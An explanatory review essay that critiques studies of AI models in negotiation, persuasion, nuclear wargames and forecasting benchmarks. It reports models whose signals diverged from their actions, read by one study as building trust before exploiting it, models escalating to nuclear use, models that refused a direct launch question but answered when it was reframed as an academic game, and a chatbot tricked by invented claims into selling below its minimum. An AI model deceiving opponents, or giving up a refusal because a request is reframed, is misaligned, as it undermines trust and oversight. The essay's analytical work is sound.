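*LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and models make concessions, but no person in it negotiated with a model. The human data come from a 2023 study in which pairs of people negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four OpenAI models were given similar instructions, and each negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times. All four are small versions from 2024 and 2025, though the paper describes them as state of the art.

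They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y the offer. The centre of the curve is d, the offers can move a total distance of 2b, a sets how quickly they move, and c sets when. From this they calculated a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds. A high value means that a negotiator made most concessions in a short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64 in negotiations that lasted 5.6 rounds on average, so their burst took up about 36% of the time, or two rounds.

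| Negotiators | Centre of buyer's offers | Buyer's rigidity | Median price | Seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,500 | 0.64 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $225,000 | 0.39 | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $225,000 | 0.11 | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | $225,000 | 0% |

People split the surplus evenly, while the models' prices favoured the buyer. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini probably made almost no concessions, since its offers centred on $225,000 and it usually paid that amount, the best price a buyer could get. The researchers suggest that it was too compliant, because its rigidity index was close to zero. But the index depends on a and not on b, so it can't distinguish steady concessions from hardly any.

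The buyers' low offers may also come from their instructions. The buyer prompts in the paper's appendix, which are for a later experiment, set a target price of exactly $225,000. If the main experiment used the same target, the buyers were doing what they were told. Instructions are a weaker explanation for the sellers' behaviour, since two of the models usually sold at the lowest price they were allowed to accept.

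In the later experiment, the researchers varied how much time pressure each side faced and how good its alternatives were. When the models had background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. With GPT-4.1-nano, it was $235,000 whether the seller was in a strong position or desperate to sell. With o4-mini, a desperate seller got $235,000 and one in a strong position got $226,300. This is better evidence of a failure to adapt, because the same model should get a higher price when the seller's position improves, whatever its general tendencies.

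*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) has a similar limitation. In the study, 216 people traded chips for real money in groups of three, and groups made up only of models then played with the same starting chips. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which summarizes this research, both kinds of group created about the same total value. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were rejected more often.

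Testing people and models in separate groups can't show whether people would learn to exploit a model's habits. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people bought a car from an early chatbot, and some got it to sell below its minimum price by inventing defects or claiming it had made a mistake. In one extreme case, the researchers got it to keep the car and give the buyer a large sum of money. Newer models may resist such claims, but a negotiation between two copies of the same model might never reveal the weakness.

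### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents traded on people's behalf. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its staff. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in the company's chat software without consulting them.

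Anthropic ran the market four times. In the real run, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants rated the results before learning which run was real or how the runs differed.

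The choice of model affected the negotiated terms. The table gives the estimated advantage of having Opus rather than Haiku, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Advantage of Opus | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 |

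The average price was about $20, so Opus gained roughly 12% to 13% on each side. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. But the price estimates use only completed sales, and Anthropic notes they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

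Random assignment makes this good evidence that Opus was the better trader in this market. But every negotiation was between two Claude agents, so the result doesn't show how either model would do against a person. The participants were colleagues who had chosen to take part, and Anthropic designed the market not to be especially competitive. One participant asked for a friendly negotiator because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice, while a professional buyer would have less reason to be gentle.

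### Persuading is not negotiating

Persuasion tests provide some of the best evidence on how models influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. In the first three, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves.

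In the fourth experiment, which used real money, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the two was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

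The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come largely from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to messages of similar length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters given extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Canvassers may also do better in person, where they normally work.

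Persuasion is part of negotiation, but the donors in this experiment had much less power than the other side in a negotiation. They decided how much to give, but they couldn't make a counteroffer or demand anything in return. The AI had nothing to give up, so it never had to decide when to concede or walk away. Any extra money donated counted as a success, whereas a negotiator can agree to a deal that is worse than no deal.

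In the earlier example of the used chair, the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay $100. If the seller persuades the buyer that the chair is worth $110, the surplus grows from $40 to $50, and an even split raises the price from $80 to $85. But a buyer who bargains well could keep the whole $10 increase, and a talkative seller might reveal that she would accept $60. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

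### How close the experiments come to real negotiation

| Study | Stakes | Other side | Knew it was an AI? | Future relationship | Free to leave | Unscripted issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Course credit, lottery | Trained MBA students | Probably | No | Yes, with a fallback payoff | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Up to 4,000 yen | Laboratory participants | Yes | No | Yes, but for nothing | No |
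| Godazgar and colleagues | Small bonus | Online participants | Believed so, wrongly | Ten rounds together | Yes, but for nothing | No |
| *LLM Rationalis?* | None for the models | Copy of the same model | Not applicable | No | Yes | Few |
| Anthropic | Real goods in one of four runs | Claude agents for colleagues | Yes | Among the owners | Yes, with other traders | Some |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (donations) | £1 per person | Online participants | Not told | No | Yes | Not applicable |

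Only the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues had people bargain with a model, and neither involved large stakes or a continuing relationship. The marketplace came closest to open-ended trading, but no people took part in its negotiations. GPT-5's 60% share is therefore evidence about one-off price bargaining with trained students, and a dealer who wanted to use GPT-5 with regular customers would have to test it with them.

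A field experiment could fill part of this gap. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) describes a registered experiment on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Participants contact real sellers and negotiate with different amounts of help from AI, ranging from information to advice on strategy. The sellers own the goods, can ignore a poor offer and can raise any issue they like. But they have little reason to expect another deal with the same buyer, so the experiment would reveal little about how lying or hard bargaining affects a long relationship.

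## Wargames and crisis simulations

Researchers can't test a model in a real nuclear crisis the way they can test its negotiating on real sellers. Military planners face the same problem with officers and officials, so they use wargames to study decisions they can't observe. In a wargame, players act as commanders or governments in an invented conflict, and their decisions in each round change the situation for the next.

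Wargame designers have long disagreed about how to decide what a move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that umpires in *Kriegsspiel*, an early wargame, used tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgment, because the rules were too slow for real operations.

Language models now play two kinds of game. In one, they choose from a fixed list of actions, and formulas determine the results. In the other, they describe their moves in their own words, and an *adjudicator*, either a person or another model, decides what happens next. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in wargames, places chess near one end of a spectrum and these open-ended games near the other.

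### Choosing from a list

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues built an early simulation in which models chose from a fixed list of actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight model-run nations, each with its own identity and history, responded to one another over 14 simulated days. Their 27 possible actions ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

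The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, created a benchmark in which models make separate foreign-policy choices about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The model is told which country it represents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No other player responds to these choices, so the benchmark measures which policies a model prefers rather than whether it could reach a goal against an adversary.

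### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next action. It then announces a *signal*, which is what it claims it will do, and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number that the models never saw. The table lists ten of the actions.

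| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender unconditionally |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 100 | Wage all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
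| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. In four of the seven scenarios, the game also ended at a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory won. The other three scenarios allowed up to 40 turns. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of being accidentally raised by one to three steps, and only the player responsible knew that it was an accident.

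| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne suggests that training it to avoid harmful answers made it less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this effect.

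However, GPT-5.2 played so few games that a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. It also faced a different mix of opponents. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, while five of its eight games with a deadline were against Gemini.

Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the rest of each scenario. For example, the instructions for one scenario with a deadline included the warning "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", which could lead a model to escalate even without a deadline.

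### Nuclear threats or nuclear use?

News reports often cite a 95% figure from Payne's games, but they disagree about whether it refers to nuclear threats or tactical nuclear use. The press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats in its headline but also quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* reports only tactical nuclear use.

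Both versions come from the paper, and its results for individual models show how both can be true. The 21 games had 42 players, counting both sides when a model played itself. All but one player chose an action of 125 or higher at some point, so both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Only 32 players reached 450, but Payne reports that at least one side did so in 95% of games, which is again 20 of 21. In the remaining game, between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went above 125.

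But the figure for nuclear use may be too high. Payne counts every action of 450 or more as tactical use, although the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. A game in which one side threatened cities would count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne reports three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games with no nuclear strikes, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81%. So both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of games, and nuclear weapons were used in between 81% and 95% of games.

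Some of that use may also have been accidental, since an accident could turn a threat at 350 into a strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that accidents could only escalate the conflict. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. They caused two of the three full-scale nuclear attacks, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in another. Gemini launched the third attack deliberately.

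The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose 450 or higher in no more than 11% of its actions. The two sides took about 31 actions in an average game. If each action had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%, of games. The percentage of games that reach 450 can therefore be very high even if most actions are much milder.

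### Where the escalation comes from

A model's escalation rate measures its propensity to escalate in a particular scenario, not its skill. Payne's rules make the two easy to confuse because the side that escalates further gains territory. A program that always chose 725 would gain territory whenever its opponent chose a lower number, so it might beat a cautious model without any skill. Adding such a program to the tournament would show how much of a model's success came from its willingness to escalate.

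The right level of escalation also depends on what a player is trying to achieve, and Payne acknowledges that the simulation doesn't specify the players' ultimate goal. In one game it was losing, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to regain territory without triggering nuclear use. A leader who gives up some territory to prevent a nuclear war loses under these rules, but many people would consider the decision good judgment.

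Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think it plausible that models escalate because of the text they were trained on, but they haven't tested this. The classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their enemies, while officials mostly express their doubts in private.

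League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the models could describe any move. At first, the players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

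They ran each version only a few times, so the results are weak evidence. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players could set their own goals and weren't limited to a list of actions. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate these factors. Researchers could compare four versions, combining either assigned or self-chosen goals with either free-form moves or a list of actions. If the model escalated only when it had an assigned goal, Payne's results would reflect the design of his game more than the models' own tendencies.

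The two explanations are compatible. An assigned goal may lead a model to escalate, while its training data may determine whether it does so through nuclear threats or by other means. Changing the goal wouldn't rule out an influence from the training data.

The rules can also affect how a crisis ends. Payne's games usually ended in a decisive victory, but RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

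The wording of a question can affect whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country that could win immediately by launching a nuclear weapon at an opponent that had none. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

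To test the effect of language, the researchers gave the models the same earlier rounds and changed only the prompt's language. As with the replayed Diplomacy turns, this keeps differences in earlier moves from affecting the comparison.

### Deception and forecasts

Payne also measured two things closer to strategic capability: whether models used deception, and how well they predicted their opponents.

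To measure deception, Payne compared each signal with the action that followed and counted them as matching if they were no more than 50 points apart. GPT-5.2's signals matched its actions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had signaled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust before exploiting it.

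The scale may create part of this pattern. Its lower actions are close together, so a model could signal 10, choose an action four steps higher at 50, and still count as honest. But a model that signalled 350 and chose 450, one step higher, would count as having misled its opponent. A model that strayed from its signals by the same number of steps at every level would therefore look more deceptive at the top of the scale.

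Another problem is that an accident can look like a model's decision to exceed its signal. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 on its last turn and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1000. Payne describes this as a game in which GPT-5.2 seemed to exploit its reputation for restraint. Across all games, models' actions exceeded their signals by at least 50 points about 105 times. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, so if Payne treated the other accidents the same way, they could account for up to 46 of those cases.

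It is also unclear whether the signals could have deceived an opponent about the current move. Payne describes a decision process in which a player sees the opponent's signal only on the next turn, when the action is already known, although another passage implies that players can consider the signal before acting. If the first description is correct, a false signal can affect only the sender's reputation.

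The forecasts are a better test of skill because the opponent's next move shows whether each one was right. On average, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much.

These averages don't give a fair ranking because the models had to predict different opponents. More than a quarter of GPT-5.2's forecasts came from the 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action. In the hide-and-seek experiment described earlier, such a comparison showed that a model did worse than a constant guess.

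### How an adjudicator rules

In an open-ended wargame, players can take actions the designers never listed, such as offering asylum to an enemy general. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that automates such games. People have since played with and against its simulated characters, according to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal. The US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), reports that some seminars at the college have used language models to speed up adjudication.

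Suppose a player wants to blockade a port and argues that the plan has a 60% chance of success. Epstein describes four methods for deciding what happens.

| Method | How the adjudicator decides whether the blockade works |
|---|---|
| Rigid | Rules or tables determine the result |
| Semi-rigid | Rules suggest a result, which the adjudicator may change |
| Free | The adjudicator relies on professional judgment |
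| Estimative | Several people estimate the odds independently, reveal them at the same time and use the median |

If the adjudicator accepts the 60%, the player has to roll 9 or higher on a 20-sided die. Another adjudicator might think the port is well defended, reduce the chance to 40% and require at least 13. If the player rolls 9 to 12, which happens one time in five, the blockade succeeds under the first ruling and fails under the second. Over five moves like this, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the choice of adjudicator changes at least one result.

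Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator the dominant player. An adjudicator who strongly believes that cyberattacks work can make a player who attempts them win, while one who doubts them can make the same player lose. A player's results would then partly measure how well the player's ideas matched the adjudicator's.

To test how much the method matters, Epstein used 378 actions from nine games about an attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the rulings could change the results. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the adjudicators.

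When the same model judged the same actions a second time, it changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14% to 16% under the free method. Switching to the other model changed only about three percentage points more, a difference that could be due to chance. The method therefore affected consistency more than the choice between these two models did.

The underlying rulings changed more than it may seem, because many rolls succeed or fail under any reasonable ruling. In the blockade example, a 20-point disagreement about the odds changes only 20% of outcomes. Likewise, a 15% change in outcomes means that the model's estimates of the odds shifted by roughly 15 percentage points on average between runs.

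Totals can hide these disagreements. A panel of four AI adjudicators reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 outcomes changed in one direction and 16 in the other. In a competitive game, those 40 outcomes could decide who wins. The scripted players couldn't respond to a changed outcome, but real players would, so one different ruling could affect the rest of the game.

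The study hasn't undergone peer review, and its author runs a wargaming consultancy. The result of its main comparison is also partly predictable, because an adjudicator who starts from a number in a rulebook has less room to vary. More consistent rulings may still be incorrect, since the rulebook may be wrong.

Favouritism is a further risk when models both play and adjudicate. Epstein cites earlier research that found AI judges tend to prefer their own text. In a tournament, a single AI adjudicator might therefore favour players based on the same model. Organizers could check for this by having several models judge the same moves without seeing which player made them.

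### Experts as judges

Human experts could rate the moves themselves, without knowing which were made by people and which by models. Evaluators would first need to check whether the experts agree with one another.

Suppose two experts classify 100 moves as sound or unsound. They both call the same 70 sound and the same 10 unsound. They disagree about the other 20, with each expert calling 10 of them sound. They agree on 80% of the moves, but much of this agreement could be due to chance. Each expert calls 80% of the moves sound, so if they chose independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

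*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is defined as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here, κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the experts had both called 40 moves sound and 40 unsound, they would still have agreed on 80%, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.60.

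Even a high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right. Two officers who learned the same doctrine may both dismiss an unusual plan that would have worked. Researchers can check a forecast of a real event against what happens, but they can't find out how an invented crisis would have ended, and no two states have fought a nuclear war to compare it with.

League and Dawson suggest partial substitutes, such as comparing models' moves with game-theoretic solutions, human play or historical cases. Historical cases carry a risk of contamination. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

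*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earliest studies to compare models with human players, using national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to account for meaningful differences between opponents.

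The first two findings concern the models' propensities. The models behaved differently from the experts, but nobody knows which choices would have produced a better outcome, so these findings don't show that the models chose worse. The third finding is closer to evidence of a lack of skill, since a good strategist should treat a reckless opponent differently from a cautious one. However, the models in that study are now several generations old.

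Blind expert ratings of how good models' moves are still seem to be rare or missing from published wargame research, including more recent studies. In *Playing the Adversary*, for example, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI-powered opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, mainly to see whether it could behave realistically and coherently. A realistic opponent doesn't necessarily play well, because it might make the same mistakes as a real government, and a brilliant one might do things that no government would consider.

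### The reasoning behind the moves

Many wargamers care less about who wins than about why the players acted as they did. Panda and Reddie argue that a wargame's value lies largely in the players' reasoning, which a discussion after the game helps reveal. Downes-Martin considers it a basic mistake to treat players' decisions as the main result of a game. The players in the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended up in a nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits this game with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

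Panda and Reddie object that games between models provide no evidence about human judgment, but measuring the models doesn't require such evidence. League and Dawson also argue that the way machines make decisions is worth studying in its own right, because leaders may increasingly rely on advice from machines.

Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which can reveal weaknesses that the scores don't. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve, but recognized that desperation might change this. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 chose a strategic nuclear threat (850) and won outright. Claude's reasoning shows that it had noticed the danger but given it too little weight.

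However, a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice. Payne made the models write their assessments and forecasts before choosing an action, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards, but this doesn't prove that the assessments influenced the choice. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

Researchers could test the connection by replaying a turn with one fact changed. They could ask Claude for its forecast many times with GPT-5.2's abandoned threat in the record, and many times with it removed. If the forecasts stayed the same, the abandoned threat probably wasn't the reason Claude expected restraint.

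## Forecasting real events

Forecasts can be checked against real events, which gives forecasting tests the independent criterion that wargames lack. Many questions concern what governments, companies or voters will do, so good answers require some understanding of other people's choices. However, the forecaster only predicts events and doesn't try to influence them.

### The Brier score

A forecaster gives an event a probability f, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which the Civilization V researchers used to check their estimates, is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, a 30% chance that a minister will resign and a 60% chance that a strike will end by Friday. The bank cuts rates, the minister stays and the strike continues. The model's score is

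((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.163.

Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring the errors makes large misses add much more to the score than small ones. The strike alone accounts for almost three quarters of this model's total error.

Squaring also makes it best to report an honest probability. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports f, the expected score is

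p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if f equals p. The table compares this rule with one that uses the plain distance between f and o. In each row, the forecaster believes the chance is 70%.

| Reported probability | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
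| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The plain error is lowest for a forecaster who claims to be certain, so a test that used it would reward exaggeration.

Brier scores are hard to interpret because their units are squared probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds therefore propose the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. They claimed that the index rewards honesty as the Brier score does. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where they work, acknowledged that this was wrong. For a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error. FRI says the mistake doesn't affect its rankings.

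### How ForecastBench chooses and adjusts questions

FRI runs ForecastBench, the best-known forecasting test for AI systems. The 2024 paper *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues) introduced it as a set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. FRI now releases 500 questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

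Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which software creates by filling templates with figures from databases on conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular month than its monthly average over the previous year. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main leaderboard, entrants also receive the platform's own forecast from about ten days earlier. On a prediction market, this forecast is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A price of 36 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 36%.

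Forecasters who joined at different times have answered different questions, so their raw scores aren't comparable. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores on market questions by subtracting the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due.

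| | Market's forecast | Market's error | Entrant's forecast | Entrant's error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Second event | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.11 |

The entrant's raw error is larger for the second event, but its adjusted score is better because its forecast was closer to the outcome than the market's. Dataset questions have no market price, so a regression uses all forecasters' results to estimate how hard each question was and how accurate each forecaster is.

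### How answers leak into tests on past events

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future, which is why Epoch AI says that ForecastBench carries no risk of contamination. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes live questions as the ideal test but notes that they can take months or years to resolve. Many researchers therefore run *backtests*, in which a model forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet.

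A fair backtest needs a model whose training data end before the event and a search tool that hides everything published afterwards. Suppose a tester asks about a November 2025 election and limits web searches to pages dated October or earlier. The search may still return an October page to which a newspaper added the winner's name in December without changing the date. The search engine may also rank old articles about the winner higher because many people have read them since.

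The choice of questions can also leak information. A backtest run in 2026 can include only questions that already have an answer. If it asks whether a company will go bankrupt by 2030, the answer is almost certainly yes, because the question would still be open if the company were still in business. A model could exploit this pattern without knowing anything about the company.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

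Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate forecasters in past tournaments. In October 2025, they led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up in November 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues later revised the estimate to May 2027.

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably already matched superforecasters on the benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of superforecasters (p = 0.41). The same was true of two systems from xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and one from Google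 DeepMind (p = 0.14). On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a test with too few questions would miss a real difference. FRI describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap.

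Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome. But FRI itself lists the old baseline as a caveat, and said it would collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

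A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post pointed out that it compared single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which may favor the humans. A group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) traces the drop to the leaderboard's formula, which adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score. Newer questions were harder, so the published scores of everyone already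 on the leaderboard fell.

### Beating the market price

Dominus also found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because some entries will look good by luck. Dominus calculates that if the 90 entries closest to the market had no real advantage over it, about two would still appear significantly better. The two that did were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already topped the same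 leaderboard.

The main test used the price from the day forecasts were due, although Dominus's opening describes the 442 entries as less accurate than the older price they had been given. The newer price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older price. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the older price, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably beat it by more than the test suggests. FRI defends using the newer price because entrants on this leaderboard can search the web, so they may be able to look it up.

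The superforecasters also saw the older price. "Parity" on market questions therefore means that the best AI system and the superforecasters improved on the market by similar, small amounts. Both had limited room to improve because about half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

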